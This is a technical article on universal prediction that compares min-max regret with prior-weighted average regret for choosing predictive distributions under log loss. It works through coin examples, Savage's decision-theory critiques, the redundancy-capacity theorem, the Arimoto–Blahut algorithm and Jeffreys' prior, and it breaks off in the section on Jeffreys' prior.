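# Min-max regret and prior-weighted average regret as criteria for choosing a predictive distribution

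## Predictive distributions, log loss and regret

Min-max regret and prior-weighted average regret are two criteria for choosing a probability forecast when nobody knows which process generates the data. Both belong to universal prediction, a field on the border of statistics and information theory. The goal is to find a single forecasting rule that does nearly as well as if the forecaster had known the process. The field developed alongside data compression and is also relevant to machine learning, since developers train language models to assign probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, in a text.

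### Forecasting a coin

Suppose a forecaster faces a coin of unknown bias. The tosses are independent, and heads comes up with a fixed probability θ, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Each θ gives a candidate distribution P_θ, and the set of these candidates is the *model class*. Before the toss, the forecaster must commit to one distribution Q over the outcomes, called the *predictive distribution*. Q need not belong to the model class. For example, if the model class contained only a fair coin and a two-headed coin, the forecaster could sensibly announce an 80% chance of heads, although neither coin has that bias.

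The usual score for such an announcement is the *log loss*, −log₂ Q(x), where x is the outcome that occurred. The 80% forecast has a loss of 0.32 bits if the coin lands heads and 2.32 bits if it lands tails. A forecast that heads is certain has zero loss on heads and infinite loss on tails.

The survey *Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998) gives several reasons for preferring log loss. Logarithms conveniently turn products of probabilities into sums of losses. The log loss is also the ideal length, in bits, of the code word for x in a compression scheme built around Q, so a poor forecast wastes storage. If Q describes how a gambler divides her money among the possible outcomes, the log loss determines the exponential rate at which her money grows. Most important here, log loss gives forecasters no incentive to distort their forecasts, because if the data come from P, no Q has a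 lower expected log loss than P itself.

Even the true distribution has some expected loss, its *entropy*. This is 1 bit per toss for a fair coin and zero for a two-headed one. It makes little sense to blame a forecaster for the entropy, so universal prediction subtracts it. The *regret* of Q on an outcome x is the log loss of Q minus that of the true model, or log₂ [P_θ(x)/Q(x)]. Luck can make it negative on a particular outcome. Its expectation under the true model cannot be negative:

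D(P_θ||Q) = Σ_x P_θ(x) log₂ [P_θ(x)/Q(x)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the coding literature calls redundancy. It is zero only when Q equals P_θ, and it is not symmetric. Forecasting a fair coin when the coin has two heads gives a divergence of 1 bit. The opposite mistake gives an infinite divergence, because half the time the coin lands tails, which the forecaster had ruled out.

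### From one toss to a sequence

With n symbols to predict, the forecaster issues a forecast for the first, sees it, issues a forecast for the second in the light of the first, and so on. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives one distribution over whole sequences:

Q(x₁…xₙ) = Q(x₁) · Q(x₂|x₁) · … · Q(xₙ|x₁…xₙ₋₁)

*Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 13* (Koolen, 2026) explains that the step also works backwards. Given any distribution Q over complete sequences, summing the probabilities of all possible continuations of x₁…x_t gives Q(x₁…x_t), and the ratio Q(x₁…x_t)/Q(x₁…x_{t−1}) is the forecast for symbol t. Choosing Q therefore settles in advance how every next-symbol forecast will depend on the data seen by then.

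The oldest example is Laplace's rule. After t tosses with h heads, it puts the probability of heads next at (h+1)/(t+2). Multiplying these forecasts gives the same distribution as averaging P_θ evenly over all values of θ. This average is not a coin of any fixed bias, since early heads make later heads more likely. On an unbroken run of n heads, the product is ½ · ⅔ · ¾ · … · n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1). If the coin is two-headed, Laplace's rule therefore has a regret of log₂(n+1) bits, or 10 bits after 1,023 tosses. The more obvious rule of forecasting the observed frequency does far worse with most other coins. Merhav and Feder point out that it gives zero probability to the first appearance of a symbol, so its loss there is infinite.

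Those 10 bits average slightly under 0.01 bits per toss, but they are not spread evenly. The first toss adds a full bit, while the 1,023rd adds log₂(1024/1023), about 0.0014 bits, a seventh of the average. Regret summed over a sequence therefore differs from regret on the next symbol after training data, though a simple identity connects them. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025) state it for log loss in *The Universality Lens*, a paper on why very large models learn well: the expected regret on symbol n is the total over n symbols minus the total over the first n−1.

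The difference affects the rates that theorists quote. Fogel and Feder (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*, report that for a smooth class with k parameters, the smallest achievable worst-case regret, averaged per symbol over the sequence, behaves like (k log n)/2n. For independent draws from an alphabet of m symbols, where k is m−1, the corresponding figure for the next symbol alone is (m−1)/2n nats, or about 0.72(m−1)/n bits. Only the first rate has a log n factor, because it includes the higher regret of early forecasts made with little data.

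A small sequence regret bounds only the average of the next-symbol regrets, so it does not guarantee a small regret at any particular moment. Feder and colleagues describe a sequence whose second half is independent of its first, which makes the forecaster's training data useless for prediction just after the midpoint. This cannot happen with independent tosses of one coin, but it presumably happens in a mild form in text whenever the subject changes.

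Language models fit neither description exactly, because developers train them on many separate texts and then test them on a new one. *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (Bondaschi and Gastpar, 2026) defines a *batch regret* for this setting, in which the forecaster sees independent training sequences and is scored only on its regret on a new sequence from the same source. With no training sequences, batch regret reduces to the ordinary sequence regret, and with sequences one symbol long, it becomes the next-symbol regret. Below, "regret" means the expected total over a whole sequence unless stated otherwise.

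### Two ways to choose

The expected regret D(P_θ||Q) depends on θ, which the forecaster does not know, and no single Q can have zero regret under two different models. Some rule has to settle the compromise. The *min-max criterion* looks to the least favourable model:

choose Q to minimise max_θ D(P_θ||Q)

The *expectation criterion* asks first for a prior w, a set of weights on the models that add up to one, and then looks to the weighted average:

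choose Q to minimise Σ_θ w(θ) D(P_θ||Q)

with an integral in place of the sum when θ varies continuously. The solution of this second problem is always the *mixture* Q_w, the prior-weighted average of the models themselves, and its next-symbol forecasts are those of Bayesian updating. Laplace's rule is the mixture for coins under a uniform prior.

Feder and colleagues compare the two criteria and criticize both. The min-max criterion is a good choice if the regret it achieves is small, but for very large model classes it usually isn't. The expectation criterion averages regret over models that are easy to learn and models that are hard to learn, and it is not obvious why a forecaster should care about that average.

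A single toss is enough to see the criteria part company. Let the class hold two models, a coin that always lands heads and a fair coin, and let q be the probability that Q gives to heads. If the coin always lands heads, the regret is −log₂ q. If it is fair, the regret is

½ log₂ (½/q) + ½ log₂ (½/(1−q)) = −1 − ½ log₂ [q(1−q)]

Raising q lowers the first expression and, when q is above one half, raises the second. The larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal, which is at (1−q)/q = ¼, or q = 0.8. The regret is then log₂ 1.25, or 0.322 bits, for either coin.

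Under the expectation criterion with equal weights, Q is the average of the two coins' distributions, so q = ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 0.75. This forecast does better with the fair coin and worse with the other.

| Rule for choosing Q | Probability of heads | Regret if always heads | Regret if fair | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst regret | 0.80 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| Smallest average regret, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
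| Smallest worst loss | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

Compared with the min-max forecast, the equal-weight mixture has 0.011 bits less regret on average and 0.093 bits more in the worst case. Whether it is the better choice depends on how seriously one takes the equal weights. With weights of 3/5 on the always-heads coin and 2/5 on the fair one, the mixture would also give heads a probability of 0.8, so the min-max forecast here minimizes average regret under that prior. The min-max regret here is also the capacity of the "Z-channel", a noisy line on which one signal always arrives intact and the other arrives as either signal with equal probability. *Information Theory Solution Sheet 3* (2009) gives this capacity as 0.322 bits, reached when the noisy signal is sent with probability 2/5, and *Problem Set 3* gives the exact value, log₂ 5 − 2.

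The table's last row comes from a different rule that is easy to confuse with min-max regret: minimising the worst expected *loss*, without subtracting the entropy. On the fair coin, every forecast has an expected loss of at least 1 bit, and only q = 0.5 achieves exactly 1 bit. That forecast also loses 1 bit on the always-heads coin, so its worst expected loss is 1 bit, and every other forecast's is higher. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove the general result that, under broad conditions, minimising the worst expected log loss means choosing the distribution of highest entropy. Here, blends of the two coins give heads probabilities from 0.5 to 1, and 0.5 has the highest entropy. The rule therefore gives the fair coin's distribution as the forecast, which has a regret of 1 bit on the always-heads coin,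 even though that coin is perfectly predictable. Grünwald and Dawid remark that in many statistical problems it is more natural to apply min-max to the discrepancy, which for log loss is the regret, than to the loss itself.

### What a guarantee of learning promises

In this setting, a forecaster learns if its regret per symbol falls to zero as the sequence length n grows. Its forecasts then become, on average, as good as those of someone who knew the true model. A learnability guarantee bounds the regret per symbol from above by a quantity that goes to zero. The guarantee here assumes that the true distribution lies in the model class.

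A *uniform guarantee* is a single bound on regret that holds for every model in the class, and Laplace's rule has one. Koolen shows that on any sequence of n tosses, the rule's log loss exceeds that of the best-fitting coin, chosen in hindsight, by at most log₂(n+1) bits. The true coin cannot fit the tosses better than that coin, so the regret per toss is at most log₂(n+1)/n bits. The forecaster therefore knows before the first toss that the regret per toss after 1,023 tosses will be below 0.01 bits, whatever the coin's bias.

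Merhav and Feder use the older name *strong universality* for the case where uniform rates exist. They contrast it with *weak universality*, in which the regret per symbol still vanishes under each model but at a rate that depends on which model is true. This *non-uniform guarantee* is the best possible for some very large classes, such as all Markov sources of unknown finite order (sources in which each symbol depends on some fixed number of the preceding ones).

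A regret bound can also be true but *vacuous*, meaning that a forecaster who ignores the data would satisfy it. On an alphabet of m symbols, a forecaster who gives every symbol probability 1/m has a log loss of exactly log₂ m bits per symbol on any sequence. The true model's expected loss is never negative, so this forecaster's regret is at most log₂ m bits per symbol, and any bound at or above that level is vacuous. The threshold is 1 bit for coin tosses and about 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. For that vocabulary, a bound of 15 bits would be hardly more informative than a vacuous one.

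A class of models can have a vacuous uniform bound on regret and still have an informative non-uniform one. In one artificial example, each model predicts with certainty a particular sequence of heads and tails that from some point on consists only of heads. For any n, the class contains a model for each of the 2ⁿ possible openings. Whatever Q the forecaster picks, its probabilities for these openings sum to 1, so at least one opening gets 2⁻ⁿ or less, and the regret under the matching model is at least n bits. The min-max regret is thus 1 bit per toss at every n, and the min-max forecast is 50% on every toss, regardless of the data. But the models can be put in a list, with a prior weight of ½ on the first, ¼ on the second, ⅛ on the third and so on. The mixture then gives every sequence at least 2⁻ʲ times the probability that the j-th model gives it, so its regret under that model never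 exceeds j bits, however long the sequence. The regret per toss is therefore at most j/n, which falls to zero as n grows for every model in the class. It is at most 0.01 bits after 100j tosses, though a forecaster who does not know j cannot say beforehand how many tosses that is.

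## 1950 to 1980: two criteria and the theorem that links them

### From worst loss to worst regret

The min-max criterion comes from statistical decision theory. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied the general problem of making a decision without knowing which probability distribution produced the data, when the loss depends on both the decision and the true distribution. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) he applied results about zero-sum games to this problem. He proved that, under weak conditions, there is a minimax solution, a rule whose largest expected loss is as small as possible.

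Leonard Savage thought that this rule needed a different measure of loss. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), first published in 1954, he compared each act with the best act available in the true state of the world. He called the difference "loss" because he found "regret" too emotional a word, but it is regret in the present sense. The two measures were equal in Wald's typical problems, because a correct decision had zero loss in every state.

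Savage's example is a man with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 unit. Using it gains him 1 if it is sound and loses him 10, through injury, if it is not. If he minimises his worst loss, he throws the ladder away. Now suppose he can have it checked free by an inspector who is right 95% of the time. If he follows the inspector and the ladder is defective, his expected loss is 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · 10 = 1.45, which is more than 1, so he still throws it away whatever the inspector reports. Minimising his worst expected regret gives a more sensible answer. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, and using a defective one has a regret of 9. Following the inspector has an expected regret of 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.10 if it is sound. Both are less than 2, the worst regret from always throwing the ladder away, so he follows the inspector.

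Minimising the worst expected loss can also make a forecaster ignore the data. Savage discusses a problem of Hodges and Lehmann, in which a forecaster sees n tosses of a coin, announces a probability q of heads for the next toss, and pays a fine of (1−q)² on heads or q² on tails. If the coin's true probability of heads is θ, the expected fine is (q−θ)² + θ(1−θ). The forecaster who minimises the worst expected fine announces ½ whatever the tosses show, because this keeps the expected fine at ¼, and any other announcement would raise it above ¼ if the coin were fair. Subtracting θ(1−θ), the counterpart of the entropy here, leaves a regret of (q−θ)². The min-max rule for this regret does use the data, and its worst expected regret is 1/[4(1+√n)²], or about 0.002 after 100 tosses.

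Savage did not think that anyone could defend the rule in general, even when it was applied to regret. His example was an even-money bet that internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. The min-max rule is to toss a fair coin to decide whether to accept, although almost anyone in 1954 would have bet against obsolescence. He found the rule acceptable mainly when the min-max regret is small compared with what one could lose under other serious proposals. A person can then answer a rival's tip by pointing out that she can lose only a little, whatever the truth. Cheap observations often make the min-max regret small, and he thought any case for the rule depended on this. Later, in the preface to the second edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

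### Adding an option and adding a model

Another objection, which Savage credits to Herman Chernoff, applies only to regret. For example, a stallholder must choose her stock before she knows the weather, and at first she can get only ice cream or sandwiches.

| Stock | Profit if dry | Profit if wet | Worst regret, first two options | Worst regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 10 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
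| Sandwiches | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Umbrellas | 2 | 12 | not available | 8 |

With two options, she minimises her worst regret by choosing ice cream. When a supplier offers umbrellas as well, she switches to sandwiches. The umbrellas raise the best possible profit on a wet day from 7 to 12, which pushes the worst regret of ice cream above that of sandwiches. The table leaves out random choices, but Savage shows that similar reversals occur when they are allowed.

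Theorists soon stated such complaints as axioms. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) used axioms to compare several criteria for decisions under ignorance. According to the study notes *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities*, one of his conditions is that adding an irrelevant option must not change the choice. The economist Leonid Hurwicz had already published his own axiomatic characterisation. According to the essay *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he took his axioms from a discussion paper by Chernoff.

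Savage accepted that the reversal shows that min-max regret does not identify the "best" act, but replied that nobody he knew had claimed it did and that it was only a rule of thumb. Avoiding reversals requires a consistent ranking of acts, and he argued that any such ranking that also respects his other principles practically amounts to having a prior. The expectation criterion avoids reversals because, with fixed weights, an act's average income does not depend on which other acts are available.

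Savage also states that a new option leaves every regret unchanged exactly when the best result in each state is already attainable without it. Forecasting under log loss meets this condition whenever the true distribution lies in the model class, because the best forecast in state θ is P_θ itself and the forecaster may already choose any distribution Q. Even if she could at first program only a few simple forecasts, a new one would not change the regrets of the others, because the benchmark is the true model rather than the best forecast on her list. She would change her choice only to adopt the new forecast. Randomisation does not matter either, because log loss is convex, so announcing the average of two forecasts never gives a higher expected loss than picking one of them by a coin toss. The objection therefore fails in the well-specified case, though it can still apply when the data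 come from outside the class.

Adding a model is different, because it adds a state of the world. For the earlier class of an always-heads coin and a fair coin, the min-max forecast of heads on one toss is 0.8. If the forecaster adds an always-tails coin, the min-max forecast drops to 0.5 and the min-max regret rises from 0.322 bits to 1 bit. Under the expectation criterion, she can add the same coin with a weight of 1%. If she splits the remaining weight equally, her forecast moves only from 0.75 to 0.7425, but her regret is 1.96 bits if the coin always lands tails. The min-max criterion has no such intermediate setting, because a model is either in the class or not, however implausible it is. Much of the judgement that a prior would express therefore goes into choosing which models to include.

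### Average regret and the mixture

In 1973 the information theorist Lee Davisson brought both criteria into data compression. He was looking for a single code that would compress the output of any source in a class almost as well as a code designed for that source. Since log loss is a code length, choosing a code is the same problem as choosing a forecast. As Feder and Merhav (1998) recount in *Hierarchical Universal Coding*, he defined two quantities, which in the present notation, and without his division by n, are

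minimax redundancy: R⁺ = min_Q max_θ D(P_θ||Q)

maximin redundancy: R⁻ = max_w min_Q Σ_θ w(θ) D(P_θ||Q)

R⁺ is the min-max regret. R⁻ is the forecaster's minimum average regret under the prior that makes this minimum as large as possible. An opponent chooses that prior and announces it before the forecaster chooses Q.

The inner minimisation in R⁻ is the expectation criterion. To solve it, write Q_w(x) = Σ_θ w(θ) P_θ(x) for the mixture and split the logarithm in the regret:

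log₂ [P_θ(x)/Q(x)] = log₂ [P_θ(x)/Q_w(x)] + log₂ [Q_w(x)/Q(x)]

Now multiply both sides by w(θ)P_θ(x) and sum over all models and outcomes. The left side becomes the average regret of Q. On the right, log₂ [Q_w(x)/Q(x)] does not involve θ, so summing over models simply replaces the weights w(θ)P_θ(x) by Q_w(x). The result is

Σ_θ w(θ) D(P_θ||Q) = I(w) + D(Q_w||Q), where I(w) = Σ_θ w(θ) D(P_θ||Q_w)

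Since I(w) does not depend on Q, and D(Q_w||Q) is zero when Q = Q_w and positive otherwise, the mixture Q_w is the only solution. Any other Q has an average regret exactly D(Q_w||Q) higher. With equal weights on the two coins, the mixture's average regret I(w) is 0.311 bits, and the forecast of 0.8 adds 0.011 bits.

I(w) is the *mutual information* between the model and the data, the average number of bits by which the data reduce uncertainty about which model is true. Equal weights on the two coins leave 1 bit of uncertainty before the toss. Tails, which has a probability of ¼ under the mixture, removes all of it. Heads raises the weight of the always-heads coin to ⅔ and leaves 0.918 bits. The average uncertainty left is ¾ · 0.918 = 0.689 bits, so the reduction is 0.311 bits. The average regret of the best forecast equals this average reduction in uncertainty. When the reduction is small,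 it is because the models make similar predictions, so not knowing which one is true adds little regret.

### Why the min-max regret equals the capacity

A model class can be viewed as a noisy communication channel. The sender picks θ, the channel turns it into data x with probability P_θ(x), and the receiver tries to work out θ from x. The *capacity* C of the channel is the largest value of I(w) over all priors w, so R⁻ = C by definition. The redundancy-capacity theorem is that the min-max regret R⁺ also equals C. The proof below assumes that the class and the set of outcomes are finite.

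One half of the theorem has a short proof. For any Q and any prior w, the largest regret is at least the average regret, which by the identity is at least the mutual information I(w). Choosing the prior that gives the largest mutual information, C, shows that every Q has a regret of at least C under some model.

The other half requires a Q whose regret never exceeds C. Let w* be a *capacity-achieving prior*, meaning one with I(w*) = C, and let Q* be its mixture. Suppose that some model P_φ had a regret above C under Q*. Shift a small share ε of the prior weight to φ, taking it from all the models in proportion. The mixture becomes Q_ε = (1−ε)Q* + εP_φ, and the mutual information under the new prior is

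(1−ε) Σ_θ w*(θ) D(P_θ||Q_ε) + ε D(P_φ||Q_ε)

By the identity, the sum over θ equals C + D(Q*||Q_ε), which is at least C. As ε shrinks, Q_ε approaches Q*, and D(P_φ||Q_ε) approaches D(P_φ||Q*), which we assumed is greater than C. So for a small enough ε, the expression is a weighted average of a number that is at least C and a number greater than C, which makes it greater than C. But no prior has a mutual information above C. This contradiction shows that no model has a regret above C under Q*, which completes the proof.

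The min-max predictor is therefore the mixture Q* under the capacity-achieving prior w*. It is unique because any other Q has average regret C + D(Q*||Q) under w*, so at least one model has a regret above C. The prior need not be unique.

Under w*, the regrets D(P_θ||Q*) average exactly C and none exceeds C, so every model with positive weight has a regret of exactly C. This is the equal-regret property. Models with zero weight can have less. In the two-coin class, both coins have positive weight and a regret of 0.322 bits under the forecast of 0.8. If a coin with a 90% chance of heads is added to the class, its regret under the same forecast is only 0.053 bits. For a single toss, the forecast and the min-max regret therefore stay the same, and the new coin gets zero weight. The capacity-achieving prior is thus not a statement of belief, since it can give zero weight to a coin that the forecaster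 thinks quite likely.

Robert Gallager proved the theorem first. MIT's *Publications* page for him dates his report, "Source Coding With Side Information and Universal Coding", to 1976, with a revision in 1979. Davisson and Alberto Leon-Garcia published a proof in 1980. Ryabko (1981), in *Comments on "A source matching approach to finding minimax codes"*, pointed out another derivation and compared it with theirs. Gallager's version also covers infinite classes, under the mild condition that P_θ(x) is a measurable function of θ, but for such classes there may be no prior that attains the capacity exactly.

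For a class of N models, C is at most log₂ N bits at any sequence length, because a mixture that gives each model a weight of 1/N never has more regret than that. C is therefore at most 10 bits in total for a thousand models and 20 bits for a million. It comes close to the log₂ N limit when one can nearly always identify the model from the data. Merhav and Feder stress that the capacity depends much more on the number of effectively distinct models than on the distances between them. For example, the KL divergence between an always-heads coin and an always-tails coin is infinite, but an equal mixture of the two has a regret of only 1 bit under either.

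In the two-coin class, a single tail identifies the fair coin, so doubt remains only if all n tosses are heads. A fair coin produces that result with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The standard formula for the capacity of a Z-channel then gives a min-max regret of 0.322 bits for one toss, 0.558 for two, 0.900 for five and 0.994 for ten. The total approaches but never exceeds log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so the regret per toss falls to zero. In general, a class has a uniform guarantee of learning if and only if its capacity divided by n goes to zero.

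### Computing the prior

The theorem was useful partly because engineers already had a method for computing capacities, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut had proposed independently in 1972. *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity Achieving Input Distributions* (2022) explains that a method of this kind is necessary because the capacity of even very simple channels is generally a transcendental number, which no computer can write out exactly.

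The Arimoto–Blahut algorithm starts from any prior that gives every model some weight. It computes the mixture Q_w and the regret of each model under it, multiplies each weight by 2 to the power of that regret, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

new w(θ) = w(θ) · 2^(D(P_θ||Q_w)) / Σ_φ w(φ) · 2^(D(P_φ||Q_w))

Models that the current mixture predicts badly gain weight, which moves the next mixture closer to them. The weights stop changing once all the models with positive weight have the same regret.

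For one toss with the two coins, the weights start equal. The regrets under the equal-weight mixture give multipliers of 2^0.415 = 1.333 for the always-heads coin and 2^0.208 = 1.155 for the fair coin. After rescaling, the always-heads coin has a weight of 1.333/(1.333 + 1.155) = 0.536. The second step repeats the calculation with the new weights.

| Steps taken | Weight on always heads | Forecast of heads | Regret if always heads | Regret if fair | Average regret, I(w) |
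|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.768 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.559 | 0.780 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

Each row also gives a lower and an upper bound on the min-max regret, because no prior's average regret can exceed the capacity and no forecast's worst regret can be below it. After two steps, the min-max regret must lie between 0.320 and 0.359 bits. Near the limit, each further step removes about three eighths of the remaining error in the weights. Convergence can be slower in other problems. In *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*, Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis (2024) find exponential rates in some cases, but in others an error that shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of steps. For a continuous class, such as coins of every bias, Chang, Fan and Davisson (1990)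 choose a finite set of models from the class and run the algorithm on those.

### How the criteria differ under log loss

Under log loss both criteria lead to mixtures, as would any other reasonable criterion, so only the choice of prior remains in dispute. Feder and Merhav note that for every predictive distribution Q, some mixture of the models has no more regret than Q under any model in the class. In the two-coin class, for example, forecasting heads with probability 0.3 has a regret of 1.737 bits if the coin always lands heads and 0.126 bits if it is fair. A forecast of 0.5, which is the mixture with all its weight on the fair coin, reduces these to 1 and 0.

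The expectation criterion takes the prior as given, while the min-max criterion derives it from the class and from the number n of symbols to predict. In the two-coin class, the min-max forecast for the first toss is 0.800 if one toss is scored, 0.786 if two are and 0.751 if ten are. A min-max forecaster must therefore know in advance how many tosses will be scored. With a fixed prior, the first forecast is the same for any n. For smooth classes, some priors, such as Jeffreys' prior, come close to the capacity for every large n.

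The derived prior also does not depend on how often a model appears in the list. Savage suggested viewing the min-max rule as a compromise within a group whose members hold different beliefs, intended to keep each member's regret small as judged by their own beliefs. He called this "flagrantly undemocratic", since an opinion counts the same whether one person holds it or a hundred do. If the list contains the fair coin nine times and the always-heads coin once, weighting all ten entries equally gives a forecast of 0.55, while the min-max forecast remains 0.8. Ignoring duplicates is an advantage if they are an accident of how someone wrote the list, but a drawback if they reflect evidence.

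The min-max forecaster's expected regret is at most C whichever model is true. For the forecaster with a prior w, expected regret averaged over w is I(w), which is never more than C, but her expected regret may be well above C under some models. Whether the lower average is worth this risk depends on how many models give higher regret and how much weight they deserve.

Savage gave an example, again with the squared fine, in which the min-max rule is a poor choice. After 100,000 tosses, the rule pulls the observed frequency of heads slightly towards ½. If the coin is exactly fair, announcing the observed frequency itself has about 0.6% more regret. But if the probability of heads is more than 0.04 away from ½, the observed frequency has less regret. Few people would choose the min-max rule here unless they already suspected that the coin was very nearly fair.

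Log loss limits how badly any mixture can fare in such a comparison. Feder and Merhav prove that for every prior w and every rival forecast Q,

Σ_θ w(θ) · 2^(D(P_θ||Q_w) − D(P_θ||Q)) ≤ 1

The exponent is the number of bits by which Q beats the mixture under model θ. If Q beats it by at least c bits on some set of models, each of them contributes at least 2ᶜ times its weight to the sum, so their combined weight is at most 2⁻ᶜ. A rival can thus beat the mixture by 10 bits or more only on models that together have less than a thousandth of the prior weight. This applies to the min-max predictor with the weights w*, and to the expectation criterion with whatever prior the forecaster chose. Minimising the average therefore also gives near-optimal forecasts for most individual models, where "most" is measured by prior weight. If w* puts nearly all its weight on a few models, a rival may still do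 much better on all the others.

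## 1981 to 1996: smooth families, where the two criteria nearly agree

The two criteria differ little for a *smooth family*, a class whose models have k real-valued parameters and whose probabilities vary smoothly with them. Coins of every bias form a smooth family with k = 1. Loaded six-sided dice form one with k = 5, since the six probabilities must add up to one. The min-max regret of a smooth family grows as (k/2) log₂ n, and so does the regret of nearly every mixture whose prior does not assign zero density to any region of the parameters. For most models, the two regrets differ by a number of bits that does not grow with n.

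### Half of log n for each parameter

The factor of one half comes from the limited precision with which data determine a parameter. Suppose a coin has landed heads in roughly half of 10,000 tosses, and a sender must describe the whole sequence. She can state a bias and then use the ideal code for a coin with that bias. If she rounds the observed frequency to the nearest tenth, stating it takes log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, but the rounding error may be as large as 0.05, which would waste about 72 bits over the 10,000 tosses. Rounding to the nearest hundredth takes 6.6 bits and wastes at most 0.7. Rounding to the nearest thousandth takes 10 bits and wastes almost nothing. The hundredth gives the shortest total of the three, and it equals 1/√n, where n is the number of tosses.

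The number of bits wasted by rounding a parameter grows as n times the square of the rounding error, so an error near 1/√n keeps the waste at about one bit, whatever n is. *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling* (Barron, Rissanen and Yu, 1998) gives 1/√n as the order of precision that best balances this waste against the bits needed to state the parameters. Each parameter then takes about log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits, and k parameters take (k/2) log₂ n. Capacity gives the same figure for a coin, because only about √n different coins can be told apart from n tosses, and N distinguishable models have a capacity of about log₂ N.

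A forecaster who predicts one symbol at a time incurs the same regret, even though she never states a parameter. Barron and colleagues show that if she plugs a good estimate into the model at each step, her regret on symbol t is about k/(2t) nats. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n grows like ln n, so her total regret is about (k/2) ln n nats, or (k/2) log₂ n bits, and doubling the length of the sequence adds about k/2 bits.

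### The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule

Laplace's rule has a regret of log₂(n+1) bits on a two-headed coin, about twice what this law gives for one parameter. Krichevsky and Trofimov (1981), in *The performance of universal encoding*, surveyed how much performance a code loses by being universal and concluded that the loss is acceptably small. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule removes the excess in Laplace's rule by adding half a head and half a tail to the counts instead of one of each. After t tosses with h heads, it gives heads a probability of (h+½)/(t+1) on the next toss.

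Suppose the first four tosses are heads, heads, tails, heads. The rule's successive probabilities for heads are 0.5, 0.75, 0.833 and 0.625, so it gives the actual outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.75, 0.167 and 0.625. Their product is 0.039, a loss of 4.68 bits. The coin that best fits these tosses has a 75% chance of heads and gives the sequence a probability of 0.105, a loss of 3.25 bits. The rule's regret is the difference, 1.43 bits. Laplace's rule has a lower regret on this sequence, 1.08 bits.

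The order reverses on long runs, and after 1,023 heads in a row the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule has a regret of 5.8 bits, against 10 for Laplace's. For an alphabet of m symbols, the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule's regret against the best-fitting model is at most ((m−1)/2) log₂ n + log₂ m on any sequence of n symbols. *Universal Coding on Infinite Alphabets* (2008) uses this bound. For coins it is ½ log₂ n + 1, or 6 bits after 1,023 tosses. No other rule can improve on this growth rate. *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008) cites Krichevsky's result that every predictor has a regret of at least ((m−1)/2) log₂ n, up to a constant, under some source of independent symbols.

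### How the prior enters the regret

The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule is also a mixture, but its prior is denser near 0 and 1 than Laplace's uniform prior. In *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, Clarke and Barron (1990) worked out how the regret of a mixture depends on its prior and on the *Fisher information* J(θ), which measures how easily P_θ can be distinguished from distributions with nearby parameters. For small δ, the KL divergence between P_θ and P_{θ+δ} over n observations is about ½ n J(θ) δ² nats. For a coin that lands heads with probability θ, J(θ) = 1/[θ(1−θ)]. This is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 for a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, because a shift of one percentage point is much easier to detect when the probability is near 0 or 1.

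Their formula follows from an approximation due to Laplace. With one parameter, let θ̂ be the value that gives the data x the highest probability. When n is large, P_θ(x), plotted against θ, has the shape of a narrow bell around θ̂, and the area under the bell is its height times √(2π/nJ(θ̂)). The prior density w hardly changes across such a narrow bell, so

Q_w(x) ≈ P_θ̂(x) · w(θ̂) · √(2π/nJ(θ̂))

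Taking logarithms gives the regret against the best-fitting model. The true model always fits the data no better than θ̂. In a passage on sources with independent symbols, *An Integral Representation of the Logarithmic Function with Applications in Information Theory* (2019) gives the limiting distribution of the shortfall in nats: half a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom. Its mean is k/2 nats, or 0.72k bits. Subtracting it gives the expected regret against the true model, which for k parameters is

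D(P_θ||Q_w) ≈ (k/2) log₂(n/2πe) + ½ log₂ |J(θ)| − log₂ w(θ)

where |J(θ)| is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. The error vanishes as n grows, provided that the prior density is continuous and positive at θ and that θ does not lie on the boundary of the parameter range.

With one parameter, the right-hand side is log₂(1/W), where W is the prior weight of an interval around θ about 4.1 standard errors wide, and a standard error is 1/√(nJ(θ)). If W is 1/16, for example, the regret is 4 bits. The interval shrinks as 1/√n, which produces the ½ log₂ n term. The prior thus affects the regret through the weight it gives to models that are indistinguishable from the true one after n observations. Doubling the prior density around the true coin reduces the regret by exactly one bit at any large n.

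### Jeffreys' prior

The formula also shows how to make the regret equal for all models. If w(θ) is proportional to √|J(θ)|, the two terms that depend on θ cancel. This choice is *Jeffreys' prior*, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys. Its density is √|J(θ)|/C_J, where C_J is the integral of √|J(θ)| over the whole family, and the regret becomes

(k/2) log₂(n/2πe) + log₂ C_J

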